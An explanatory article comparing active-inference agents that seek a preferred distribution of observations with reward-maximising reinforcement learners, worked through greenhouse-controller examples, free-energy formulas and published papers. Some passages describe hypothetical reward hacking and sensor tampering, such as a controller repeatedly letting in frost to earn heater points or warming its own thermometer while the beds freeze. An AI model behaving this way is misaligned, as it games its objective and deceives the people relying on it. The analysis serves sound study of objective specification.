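# Agents that seek a preferred distribution of observations, compared with agents that maximise reward

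## Which two kinds of agent are being compared?

Reinforcement learning and active inference are two frameworks for describing and building systems that choose actions. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to maximise the running total of a number called reward. An active inference agent instead has a probability distribution over what it should sense, or over the conditions it should be in, and acts so that its experience comes to follow that distribution and keeps following it. The two frameworks share much of their mathematics, and they lead to the same behaviour on some problems but not on others. Knowing where they differ is useful to people who worry about machines that game their objectives or never stop optimising.

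A simple greenhouse controller can illustrate most of the terms. Every ten minutes it reads a thermometer, and it can switch a heater on or off and open or close a vent.

### States, observations and models

The controller is the agent. The state, written s, is the condition of the world at one time step, which here means the actual temperature of the air around the plants and anything else that affects what happens next, such as a jammed vent. The observation, written o, is what the sensors deliver, here the thermometer's reading. The reading can differ from the actual temperature, since a thermometer in direct sun reads high and a cheap one fluctuates by a degree. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for a creature with temperature receptors, where the felt warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source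 is a hidden state that the creature has to infer.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, for instance "heater on whenever the air is below 20 degrees". In active inference, the word usually means a fixed sequence of actions, such as "heater on, heater on, vent open". Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, warn about the two meanings and use "action sequence" for the second, narrower one. An agent following a rule can respond when a cloud passes over and the air cools, but an agent following a fixed sequence has to stop and plan again first.

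The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a number of time steps, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward for each state, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, if the air is at 18 degrees and the heater is on, the air might reach 19 by the next step with probability 0.8 and stay at 18 with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

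In an MDP the agent knows what state it is in, but the greenhouse controller doesn't because it has only the thermometer. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case by adding a set of observations and the probability P(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions in such problems. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and acts on the belief.

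To do that, the controller needs a generative model, a probabilistic account of how states change under its actions and how they produce observations. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) gives the core of this model as P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s). Suppose that, under the controller's model, the air has a 0.7 chance of being near 22 degrees, and the thermometer has a 0.95 chance of reading near 22 when the air is near 22 and a 0.1 chance when it is not. The chance of a reading near 22 is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.695. After such a reading, the controller's belief that the air is near 22 rises from 0.7 to 0.665 / 0.695, or about 0.96. That rise depends on the 0.95 and the 0.1. If somebody wraps the thermometer in a warm cloth, both figures are wrong, and the controller cannot tell from the reading alone.

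Active inference agents always have a generative model, but only some reinforcement learning agents use a model. "Model-based" methods learn or receive a model and plan with it, while "model-free" methods learn what to do directly from experience.

### Reward, return and the reward hypothesis

Reward is a single number that the agent receives at each time step. The return is the sum of those numbers over time. If the controller's reward is the thermometer reading in degrees, readings of 20, 21 and 22 give a return of 63.

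The sum is often discounted, which means that a reward's weight is multiplied by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, the same three readings add up to 20 + 0.9 × 21 + 0.81 × 22 = 56.72. Da Costa, Sajid and their co-authors explain that without discounting, an endless sum of rewards may not have a finite value. For example, a constant 22 degrees adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 220 with γ = 0.9. Discounting is unnecessary when the task has a fixed end.

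*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the reward as something the user defines to encourage some desired behaviour. This practice rests on the reward hypothesis, which the literature credits to Richard Sutton. According to this hypothesis, people can restate whatever they mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

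Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the claim to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, a history being a finite string of observations and actions. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: the ranking covers every pair of options, if only by calling them equal.
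- Transitivity: the ranking does not run in circles.
- Independence: if X ranks above Y, then a lottery between X and some third option Z ranks above the same lottery with Y in X's place.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These four conditions already yield a kind of reward, because each step's reward can be defined as the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has ever happened, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. They prove that a goal meets all five conditions exactly when its ranking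 can be reproduced by an expected sum of discounted rewards, where each reward can be computed from the latest observation and action alone and each step has its own discount factor.

These conditions are fairly demanding. Completeness excludes a grower who has no view on how many tomatoes a tank of heating oil is worth. Independence excludes a grower who is indifferent between a warm day and a cool one but would rather toss a coin than settle on either. A target that puts probability one half on each kind of day produces this same ranking.

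Critics have challenged the reward hypothesis on similar grounds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the three dogmas because a reward function can encode only goals whose parts can be compared and measured on a common scale. The paper recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, disputes their view that a single number covers the general case and that methods with several objectives serve only special cases. Reward remains useful despite these objections, but it has drawbacks as a way of describing goals, and a preferred distribution is one possible alternative.

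### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

Understanding that candidate requires three quantities from information theory. Suppose there are two outcomes: the thermometer reads near 22 degrees (from 21 to 23), with probability 0.9, or it does not, with probability 0.1. All logarithms here are natural.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability, so rarer outcomes have higher surprisal. A reading near 22 has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, about 0.105, and any other reading has one of −ln 0.1, about 2.303. Researchers often call it "surprise", but Da Costa, Sajid and their co-authors note that the term does not imply that the agent experiences surprise.

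Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, so it measures how spread out the distribution is. For two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. With two outcomes, entropy is highest when they are equally likely, at 0.693, and zero when one of them is certain.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution, Q, is from another, C. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of Q's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to C's. Here C is the 0.9 and 0.1 from above, and Q is the controller's prediction of what it will read if it does nothing, 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), about 0.511. It also equals the average surprisal of the predicted readings, scored under C (1.204), minus Q's own entropy (0.693). The measure is not symmetric (swapping Q and C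 gives 0.368), and it is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome to which C gives none.

If the controller finds a plan that gives a 90 per cent chance of a reading near 22, Q equals C and the divergence is zero. If a better heater made that reading certain, the divergence would rise again, to ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.105. An agent that minimises only this divergence therefore chooses the plan with the 90 per cent chance, while an agent that earns a point for every reading near 22 chooses the plan that makes the reading certain.

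### The preferred distribution

In active inference, C is the preferred distribution, meaning the probabilities that the agent's observations, or the underlying states, are meant to have. Da Costa, Sajid and their co-authors describe the agent's task, in the fully observed case, as "reaching and remaining at a target distribution" over states. The agent therefore has to stay at the target after reaching it. A greenhouse controller, for example, has to keep the temperature near 22 degrees tonight and tomorrow night, whereas a chess program is finished when it gives mate.

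The agent ranks its plans by expected free energy, which is the KL divergence from C plus a penalty for observations that leave the state unclear.

C expresses the agent's preferences, yet formally it is a set of probabilities inside the agent's own model, like its forecasts. In the discrete state-spaces paper, Da Costa and colleagues describe an "optimism bias" in which the model treats preferred sensations as more likely. This makes courses of action that lead to those sensations more plausible, and the agent then carries out the plausible ones. A preference in this sense is an expectation that the agent fulfils by acting. They also note that a designer may state preferences over states or over observations. For a greenhouse, the designer could specify that the air should be near 22 or that the thermometer should read near 22, and the choice can matter a lot.

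It is debatable whether seeking a preferred distribution differs in substance from maximising reward. Sajid and colleagues concede that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse, but they maintain that matching a distribution is a different aim from spending all one's time in the single best state.

### Where the two traditions come from

The reward side descends from economics and control engineering. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory of 1944 described a rational chooser as one who maximises the average utility of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1950s Richard Bellman and his colleagues worked out how to do this over many steps, under the name of dynamic programming. The central equation defines the value V of a state as the reward there plus the expected value of the next state under the best available action:

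V(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

When the task has a last step, one can solve the equation backwards. The greenhouse controller would first decide what to do at 5.50 in the morning for every possible temperature, then use those answers to decide what to do at 5.40, and so on back to the evening. Da Costa and colleagues trace this method, called backward induction, to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof about chess. Reinforcement learning adopted the equation and added ways to approximate its solution when the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list.

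Active inference comes from neuroscience and is based on the free energy principle, which Karl Friston developed at University College London. The argument starts from the fact that a living thing survives only within a narrow range of conditions, such as water for a fish. The long-run distribution of its states must therefore have low entropy. Entropy is average surprisal, so a creature that persists keeps the surprisal of what it senses low over time. It cannot compute that surprisal directly, because that would require summing over every possible hidden cause of its sensations, but it can compute an upper bound, called variational free energy, using a generative model. The creature lowers this bound through perception, which improves its beliefs, and through action, which changes what it senses.

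In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) used this idea to challenge the use of reward. Their test case was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must park near the top of a hill too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Instead of a reward, they specified a bell-shaped distribution around the parking spot. They then built a training world with extra forces that drew the car there, and tuned the forces until the car's long-run distribution came close to the desired one. With its own control switched off, the car went through 16 trials in this world and learned to expect such motion. The researchers then removed the forces and let the car act. It backed up, gathered speed, climbed the hill and held its place with a little throttle, and a simulated wind hardly disturbed it.

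The result supports a narrower claim than the paper's opening one, which is that the experiment calls into question the need for reinforcement learning or control theory. Before the car learned anything, the researchers solved an optimisation problem to design the training world, and, as they say, they gave the car the correct form of the equations of motion. The desired distribution also specified where the car should end up, as a reward usually does. Still, the researchers specified the task purely as a distribution to reach and keep, and this produced competent behaviour, including the awkward first move away from the goal.

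Three years later, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, made the case on conceptual grounds. They argue that theories of optimal behaviour are circular, because they define optimal behaviour as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They drop the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and put its content into the agent's prior beliefs about which states it will pass through. The agent then acts to make those beliefs come true. They hold that any optimal policy can be specified this way. That is a strength in a general theory of behaviour, but it also means that a foolish objective can be translated into prior beliefs as easily as a wise one. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, wrote the aim as a KL divergence between the states an agent desires and the states it can attain.

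### Two greenhouse controllers and two ways to fail

The comparison needs two versions of the greenhouse controller, with the same thermometer, heater and vent.

The warmth maximiser receives one point of reward per degree on the thermometer at each time step, so it gets 18 points at 18 degrees and 30 at 30. It chooses actions to make the return large. Its grower chose this reward because they believed that plants like warmth.

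The 22-degree controller has a preferred distribution over readings, C. C gives 22 degrees a probability of 0.5, 21 and 23 degrees 0.2 each, and all other readings 0.1 combined. The controller chooses actions that bring its predicted distribution of readings close to C.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the reward-maximising controller, because the two controllers differ in what the grower asked for as well as in the form of the objective. One objective rises with temperature without limit, while the other peaks at 22 degrees. A grower could just as well write a reward that peaks at 22 degrees, or a C that puts most of its probability on the hottest readings on the scale. Any advantage of the second controller may therefore come from the choice of 22 degrees and not from active inference.

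Both kinds of agent can go wrong. Reward hacking, a failure of reward-maximising agents, means scoring well on the specified objective in a way the designer did not want. Sajid and colleagues use a thermostat to show how hard a reward is to write, asking whether the agent should get positive reward only for turning on the heating in winter. Suppose a grower gives a greenhouse controller a point each time the heater comes on in cold weather. The controller can then score points all night by repeatedly opening the vent to let the frost in, closing it, and switching on the heater, while the seedlings die.

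Sensor tampering means altering a sensor's reading without changing what the sensor is meant to measure, so that the objective looks satisfied. If the heater's outlet blows across the thermometer, a few short bursts of warm air can hold the reading at 22 degrees while the beds at the far end are at 9. The 22-degree controller's preferences are over readings, so it then has exactly the observations it prefers. The warmth maximiser could use the same trick, but would blow harder to push the reading higher.

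The comparison raises three questions. The first is whether the agent ever stops. The warmth maximiser gains from every further degree, while the other controller has a target it can in principle reach, though it must then hold that temperature as the weather changes. The second is whether the agent can cheat. Both controllers measure the greenhouse only through a thermometer, and both have a heater that can warm the thermometer directly. The third is who sets the target. Someone chose 22 degrees, perhaps for tomatoes, but by next spring the crop may be lettuces, a new grower may want a different temperature, or the controller may have learned its preferences during a winter when a vent was broken.

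## How does an agent act on a preferred distribution?

An active inference agent acts on its preferred distribution by repeating a short planning cycle. It infers the state it is probably in, predicts the observations that each sequence of actions would bring, and gives each sequence a score, the expected free energy G. It then turns the scores into probabilities, takes one action, and begins again when the next observation arrives. The preferred distribution C enters the cycle only through the score, so the formula for G determines how the preference affects the agent's actions. Researchers still disagree about where that formula comes from and which version is basic.

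### One planning cycle

Suppose the greenhouse air is either warm or cool, and the thermometer reads either "warm" or "cool" and is right 90 per cent of the time. The grower wants seedlings that can stand some cold, so C gives warm readings a probability of 0.7 and cool readings 0.3. The controller looks one step ahead and can set the heater to on or off.

The agent first infers the state. It had thought warm and cool air equally likely, but the thermometer now reads "cool", so by Bayes' rule the probability that the air is warm falls to 0.1. In larger problems, where the exact calculation takes too long, the agent approximates it by minimising variational free energy, which is low when a belief explains the reading well and stays close to the previous belief.

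Next the controller predicts the thermometer reading with the heater on and with it off. Suppose that with the heater on, warm air always stays warm and cool air becomes warm with probability 0.7. With the heater off, warm air stays warm half the time and cool air always stays cool. The air is currently warm with probability 0.1, so the chance of warm air at the next step is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 with the heater on and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 with it off. Because the thermometer is wrong one time in ten, the chance of a warm reading is 0.684 with the heater on and 0.14 with it off.

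The score G is the sum of two parts, measured in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). The first is the KL divergence from C, which is about 0.001 with the heater on and 0.680 with it off. The second is a penalty for noise in the thermometer, which is 0.325 for both plans. G is therefore 0.326 for "on" and 1.005 for "off".

The controller turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, raising e to the power of minus each score and dividing each result by their total. "On" gets 0.66 and "off" gets 0.34. In the standard scheme described by Da Costa and colleagues, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with the same action and takes the action with the largest total. Here, the controller turns the heater on. Ten minutes later it receives a new reading, updates its belief and plans again.

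Longer plans soon take a lot of computation to evaluate. With a heater and a vent there are four combined actions per step, so looking two hours ahead in ten-minute steps means scoring 4 to the power of 12, or nearly 17 million, sequences. One remedy that Da Costa and colleagues describe is to add up each sequence's score step by step and drop the sequence once its running total is well above the lowest score so far.

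An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions also makes no use of what it learns along the way. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, found that rules that respond to the state did better than fixed sequences in a maze where actions had random effects. Another scheme, sophisticated inference, scores each action on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing low-G actions in whatever state it reaches.

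### The formula and its second form

Write Q(s) for the states the agent predicts under a plan and Q(o) for the observations it predicts. For a single future step,

G = KL[ Q(o) ‖ C(o) ] + Σ Q(s) H[ P(o | s) ]

The KL divergence is the risk and the sum is the ambiguity. The sum averages H[P(o | s)], the entropy of the observations in a given state, over the states the plan is likely to lead to. For a plan with several steps, the agent usually adds up G over the steps.

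Writing the KL divergence as average surprisal under C minus the entropy of Q(o) gives another form:

G = − Σ Q(o) ln C(o) − ( H[ Q(o) ] − Σ Q(s) H[ P(o | s) ] )

The bracket is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that would remain if the agent knew the state. What is left is the part that the state accounts for, which information theorists call the mutual information between observation and state. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the observation can be expected to teach the agent about the state. By Bayes' rule, it equals the average KL divergence between the agent's belief after the observation and its belief before:

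G = − Σ Q(o) ln C(o) − Σ Q(o) KL[ Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ]

In this form, a plan scores well if it leads to observations that are highly probable under C (pragmatic or extrinsic value) and informative (information gain or epistemic value).

The two forms agree only if the belief after the observation is the one that Bayes' rule gives. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that G otherwise contains a further positive term, the average KL divergence between the agent's approximate belief and the exact one. An agent that uses the short form omits this term and can overestimate what it will learn. For example, a controller that becomes certain of the temperature after every noisy reading would expect more information from its thermometer than the thermometer can supply.

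When the agent is also unsure about fixed quantities in its world, such as how fast the heater warms the air, G has one more term, which Nuijten and colleagues call novelty. Novelty is the information that observations are expected to give about those quantities. Subtracting it from the score gives the agent a reason to try the heater just to find out what it does.

### Three thermometers

It is easiest to see how risk and ambiguity interact when the controller has to choose between three measuring devices. The preferred distribution, C, is still 70 per cent warm and 30 per cent cool, and the air has a 70 per cent chance of being warm whichever device it chooses.

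- A stuck thermometer always reads "warm". Its readings depart from C, so the risk is ln(1 / 0.7), or 0.357. The ambiguity is zero because the reading is perfectly predictable. G is 0.357 nats.
- A coin-flip display reads "warm" with probability 0.7 regardless of the air. The risk is zero, since the readings have exactly the preferred frequencies. But knowing the state does not help at all to predict the reading, so the ambiguity is the full entropy of a 70/30 coin. G is 0.611.
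- An accurate thermometer always reports the true state. Its readings are also 70/30, so the risk is zero, and the reading is certain once the state is given, so the ambiguity is zero too. G is 0.

The coin-flip display and the accurate thermometer both produce readings with exactly the frequencies in C, yet the coin-flip display gets the worst score and the accurate thermometer gets the best. The stuck thermometer scores between them, although it never shows the cool readings that C includes. After a softmax, the accurate thermometer has a probability of 0.45, the stuck one 0.31 and the coin 0.24. The agent therefore favours readings whose variety comes from the world and tells it something about the world, not just readings with the preferred frequencies.

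This gives limited protection against an agent that satisfies its preferences with noise. Suppose the honest thermometer is right only 85 per cent of the time. Its readings are then warm with probability 0.64, which adds a risk of 0.008, and its ambiguity is 0.423. The total of 0.431 is worse than the stuck thermometer's 0.357. With this C, an honest thermometer has to be right about 89 per cent of the time before it scores better than the stuck one. This limit matters for an agent that can tamper with its own sensors.

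The advantage of the accurate thermometer also depends on the controller's uncertainty. If the controller already knows that the air will be warm, the accurate thermometer will read "warm", just like the stuck one. The controller learns nothing from either, and both score 0.357. A plan that makes the air certain to be warm therefore scores worse than one that gives it a 70 per cent chance of being warm and measures it perfectly, just as certainty scored worse than a 90 per cent chance when C specified 90 per cent.

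### Preferences over states and preferences over observations

If a designer defines the preferred distribution C over states instead of observations, the risk becomes the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states, and the ambiguity does not change. Da Costa and colleagues use this version for partially observable problems.

If we score the three devices again with a preference for air that is warm 70 per cent of the time, the accurate thermometer still scores 0 and the coin-flip display 0.611, but the stuck thermometer now scores 0 as well. The air has the preferred distribution whatever the device displays, and the stuck reading is perfectly predictable. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the reading is when the state is known, so it does not penalise the stuck thermometer for revealing nothing about the state. A one-step score therefore gives a controller with preferences over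 states no reason to favour a working thermometer over a stuck one. The controller has a reason only if its planning accounts for how later actions will depend on the readings.

The two kinds of preference are linked, because a distribution over states implies one over observations. If a thermometer is right 90 per cent of the time and the air is warm 75 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of the readings will be warm. But a preferred distribution over observations may not correspond to any distribution over states. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the relation between the various formulas for G, and the 2026 version, by Champion and colleagues, gives a small example. A sensor with two readings is right 60 per cent of the time, and the agent prefers the readings in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2. Solving for the states that would produce those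 proportions gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. In the greenhouse, a thermometer this inaccurate would give warm readings only 60 per cent of the time even if the air were always warm, so no preference about the air corresponds to a preference for 80 per cent warm readings.

An agent can still plan with the 0.8 and 0.2, getting as close as it can, but it will never match them exactly. Problems arise when a designer wants preferences over both states and readings in the same system, or switches from one to the other and assumes that nothing else has changed. Even when the preferences match, the scores can differ. For example, suppose the thermometer is right 90 per cent of the time and a plan makes the air certain to be warm. The risk is ln(1 / 0.75), or 0.288, when measured on states, but only 0.116 when measured on readings, because the noise in the thermometer hides part of the departure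 from the target.

Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in this respect, since they always imply a valid distribution over readings. They also recognise why designers often specify preferences over observations instead. A designer can name a preferred state only when the model already has states that a person can interpret, and the states a neural network learns may not match a clear category such as "warm".

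Researchers differ in what they define preferences over. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) studies agents in a grid world with preferences over states, specifically the agent's own location, and notes that a designer could instead treat reward as one more thing the agent observes. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) places preferences on a neural network's learned internal states because its planner works entirely with those states, and translating them back into observations would take an extra step.

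That paper also shows how loosely the field uses its terms. The quantity it labels "risk" is the average surprisal under the preferences, without the entropy that a KL divergence would subtract. Leaving out the entropy changes the result. Scored this way on their readings, the stuck thermometer gets 0.357, the accurate one 0.611 and the coin 1.222, so the agent prefers the stuck thermometer, which has the lowest score. Without the entropy term, the agent seeks the single most preferred outcome, much as a reward maximiser does.

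### Three readings of "maintain a distribution"

Keeping to a distribution can mean at least three things. An agent might match C at each time step, match a distribution over whole trajectories, or spend the right share of its time in each state over the long run.

Da Costa and colleagues define G for a fully observed problem as the KL divergence between predicted and preferred trajectories, where a trajectory is the entire sequence of future states. Because this takes a lot of computation, they approximate it with a sum of separate divergences, one for each step, which leaves out how the steps depend on one another. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) instead describes a long-run goal, in which the agent tries to make the preferred distribution the stationary distribution of the process, meaning one that stays the same from each step to the next.

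Three greenhouse controllers show how much these can differ. The example assumes a perfect thermometer, a C of 70% warm and 30% cool at every step, and preferred trajectories that match what independent 70/30 draws would produce. Controller A makes a new 70/30 draw at every step to set the air to warm or cool. Controller B makes one 70/30 draw at the start and keeps that temperature. Controller C3 repeats a timetable of seven warm steps and three cool ones. The divergences below are for the first ten steps, as predicted before any draw.

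| Controller | Sum of step-by-step divergences | Divergence over the whole trajectory | Long-run share of warm steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new draw at every step | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| B: one draw at the start | 0 | 5.50 | 100% or 0% |
| C3: timetable | 6.11 | 6.11 | 70% |

Measured one step at a time, controller B is faultless, because the air has a 0.7 chance of being warm at any given moment. But in three runs out of ten, the plants get no warmth at all. The trajectory measure penalises this, because a run of ten identical temperatures is very unlikely under C. The timetable is probably what a real grower wants, but it scores worst on both measures that a planner computes, because it makes the temperature at each step certain instead of 70/30. A grower who wants the timetable would have to give C different values for different hours.

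Controller B also shows that the long-run reading requires more than a stationary distribution. Its 70/30 distribution is stationary because the probabilities never change, but no single greenhouse spends 70 per cent of its time warm. A stationary distribution guarantees that each greenhouse spends the right share of its time in each state only if the process keeps moving among all the states, whichever one it started in.

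The agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, so no single planning cycle calculates occupancy. Whether it keeps to C for a whole season depends on the combined effect of many cycles, and a designer has to check that separately.

### Where does G come from?

Supporters of active inference have often presented G as a consequence of the free energy principle. They argue, in outline, that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose the plans it expects to lead to the least free energy. Millidge and colleagues accept this argument but ask why the free energy of the future should be G in particular.

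Millidge and colleagues construct the free energy of the future (FEF), which they regard as a more natural candidate than G. The only difference is that FEF contains the agent's belief about the state after the future observation, as ordinary variational free energy does, while G contains its belief before that observation. FEF is an upper bound on the average surprisal of future observations, so lowering FEF also limits surprisal. G equals FEF minus the information gain. When inference is good, that puts G below the average surprisal, and an agent can lower G by gathering information while surprisal stays high. They conclude that the drive to explore is in G "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future.

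They then propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), which is the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires, taken over observations and states together. It equals G without the ambiguity term. Applying all three formulas to the three devices, with preferences over readings and exact inference, gives these scores in nats:

| Device | G | FEF | FEEF |
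|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck thermometer | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Coin-flip display | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Accurate thermometer | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |

The accurate thermometer has the best G, but its readings have a higher average surprisal than those of the stuck one, which illustrates the criticism of G. A controller that minimised FEF would choose the stuck thermometer. Millidge and colleagues recommend FEEF partly because it contains the same information term as G, but in this example the other part of FEEF rises by the same 0.611 when the readings become informative. The two cancel, so a FEEF controller has no preference between a thermometer and a coin. FEEF's derivation may be cleaner, but G better distinguishes a measurement from noise. Millidge and colleagues object to the claim that the free energy principle requires G, not to using G.

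Champion and colleagues ask which of the four formulas for G in the literature could serve as a definition from which the others follow. The four are: risk over observations plus ambiguity, risk over states plus ambiguity, the form with information gain and pragmatic value, and one that combines an entropy with an expected energy. Starting from risk over observations, they recover the information-gain form exactly and the other two as upper bounds, but they find no rigorous justification for that starting point. Risk over states does have a justification, given in a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, based on the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future step. From there, however, they recover only the entropy-and-energy form, not the information-gain form.

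The abstract of the 2024 version concludes that an agent cannot have arbitrary preferences over observations when risk is defined over observations. The abstract of the 2026 version limits this restriction to sensors that lose information, and the discussion adds that it applies when a designer needs preferences over both states and observations. Working implementations that use one or the other are coherent.

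In defence of G, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) states that the form of G is inherited from the path integral formulation of the free energy principle, which starts from the probabilities of entire paths through time. Champion and colleagues examine this derivation in Friston and colleagues' 2023 work and find that it depends on the strong condition that random fluctuations are vanishingly small and the senses nearly noiseless. Under that condition the different formulas agree, but the ambiguity term has no effect. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. That is a sensible design choice, but the derivation does not cover an agent whose thermometer is wrong one time in ten.

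Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries show that an agent minimising ordinary variational free energy also minimises G plus a cost for changing its beliefs, if its model contains certain extra factors that they call epistemic priors. These make informative situations more probable in advance. Planning and perception can therefore run on the same procedure, which is useful to engineers. The result is weaker as an answer to Millidge and colleagues, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the epistemic priors to supply the terms whose origin was in question.

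Even with those priors, ordinary inference is not enough for planning, because an agent that assumes it will reach its goal and works backwards may infer that it will be lucky. The greenhouse controller could infer a warm night from its preference for warmth and leave the heater off. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) combines the epistemic priors with a correction, due to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, that penalises plans that rely on lucky outcomes. In three grid worlds, agents with both the priors and the correction did better than agents that lacked either one. Those experiments support G as a practical objective for agents that have to look for information, whether or not it can be derived from the free energy principle.

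## Is a preferred distribution a reward function under another name?

A single formula converts any reward function into a preferred distribution C, and its inverse converts C into a reward function, so the two are interchangeable in principle. An agent may still behave differently after the conversion, depending on how random its environment is, how it plans, and whether it tries to match C or only to reach C's most probable outcome.

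### The translation

Da Costa and colleagues define the preferred distribution for a reward R as

C(s) = exp(β R(s)) / Σ exp(β R(s′))

The sum runs over all states, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets how sharply C concentrates on the states with higher rewards. Suppose the greenhouse can only be at 18, 20 or 22 degrees, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, C gives the three temperatures probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. With β = 5, the probability of 22 degrees is 0.993. With β = 0.1, the three probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

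Taking logarithms converts the preferred distribution C back into a reward function. R(s) equals ln C(s) divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every state and so does not affect the choice between plans of equal length. This works only if C gives every state a nonzero probability. If C gives frost zero probability, the reward for frost is minus infinity, and the standard MDP allows only finite rewards.

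Rewards add up over time, so the preferred distribution C for a whole trajectory is the product of the distributions for its steps. A reward over states therefore translates into preferences that treat the steps as independent. A grower who wants warm nights to come in runs of three can express that preference in a C over trajectories, but the matching reward depends on the history as well as the current state.

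G contains more than the translated reward. In a fully observed world, where there is no ambiguity, substituting the formula for C gives

G = − β × (expected return) − (entropy of predicted states) + constant

The agent therefore trades reward against variety, and one nat of entropy is worth 1/β units of reward. Suppose warm air earns one point and cool air earns none. One plan makes warm air certain, and a second plan gives it a probability of 0.9. The second plan gives up 0.1 of a point and gains 0.325 nats of entropy. The controller therefore prefers the second plan whenever β is below 3.25, which is the same as C giving warm air a probability below 0.963.

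### When β is very large

As β grows, the entropy matters less. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, every action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward. This holds in MDPs with known transition probabilities and extends to POMDPs if the agent's inference is exact.

As β goes to infinity, C gives every state except the best ones a probability of zero. An agent that used this limiting C would give an infinite score to any plan that might miss the best states. In a greenhouse where every plan might miss them, it could not rank its plans at all. The theorem instead takes the best plan for each finite β and describes what those plans approach as β grows. In practice, it describes an agent with a very large β rather than one with absolute preferences.

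When several sequences earn the same expected reward, the agent chooses the one whose future has the highest entropy. If 21 and 23 degrees are equally good, the controller prefers a plan that leads to either with equal probability over one that leads to 23 for certain. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, which is generous, because a future can be varied without giving the agent more choices. A gust of wind that moves the air to 21 or 23 at random raises the entropy as much as a working vent would. In a POMDP, the tie-break also subtracts the expected ambiguity, so the agent favours varied futures that its sensors can tell apart.

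Maximising reward over fixed action sequences is also a weaker condition than Bellman optimality. A state-action policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state at any time. Da Costa and colleagues show that, in the large-β limit, the standard active inference scheme is Bellman optimal for a planning horizon of one step, but not in general for longer horizons.

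A two-step problem shows why. The controller earns a point only if the air is at 22 degrees at the end.

- A long burst from the heater takes the air to 20 or 24 degrees, with equal probability. From 20 a short burst then brings it to 22, and from 24 opening the vent does. The wrong second action misses.
- A short burst takes the air to 21 degrees, from which it reaches 22 with probability 0.6 whatever the controller does next.

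A controller that can respond to the result of its first action should start with the long burst, because it can then reach 22 for certain. But the standard scheme scores fixed sequences. "Long burst, short burst" and "long burst, vent" each succeed half the time, while every sequence that starts with the short burst succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the standard controller picks the short burst. It will plan again after the first step, but by then it has lost the better option.

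Another weakness of the standard scheme, when β is smaller, is that an action can rank higher just because more sequences begin with it, since the scheme adds up the weights of those sequences. For example, an action that begins four sequences, each with a G of 2, gets a total weight of 0.541. It ranks above an action that begins one sequence with a G of 1, which gets 0.368, even though each of its four sequences is worse.

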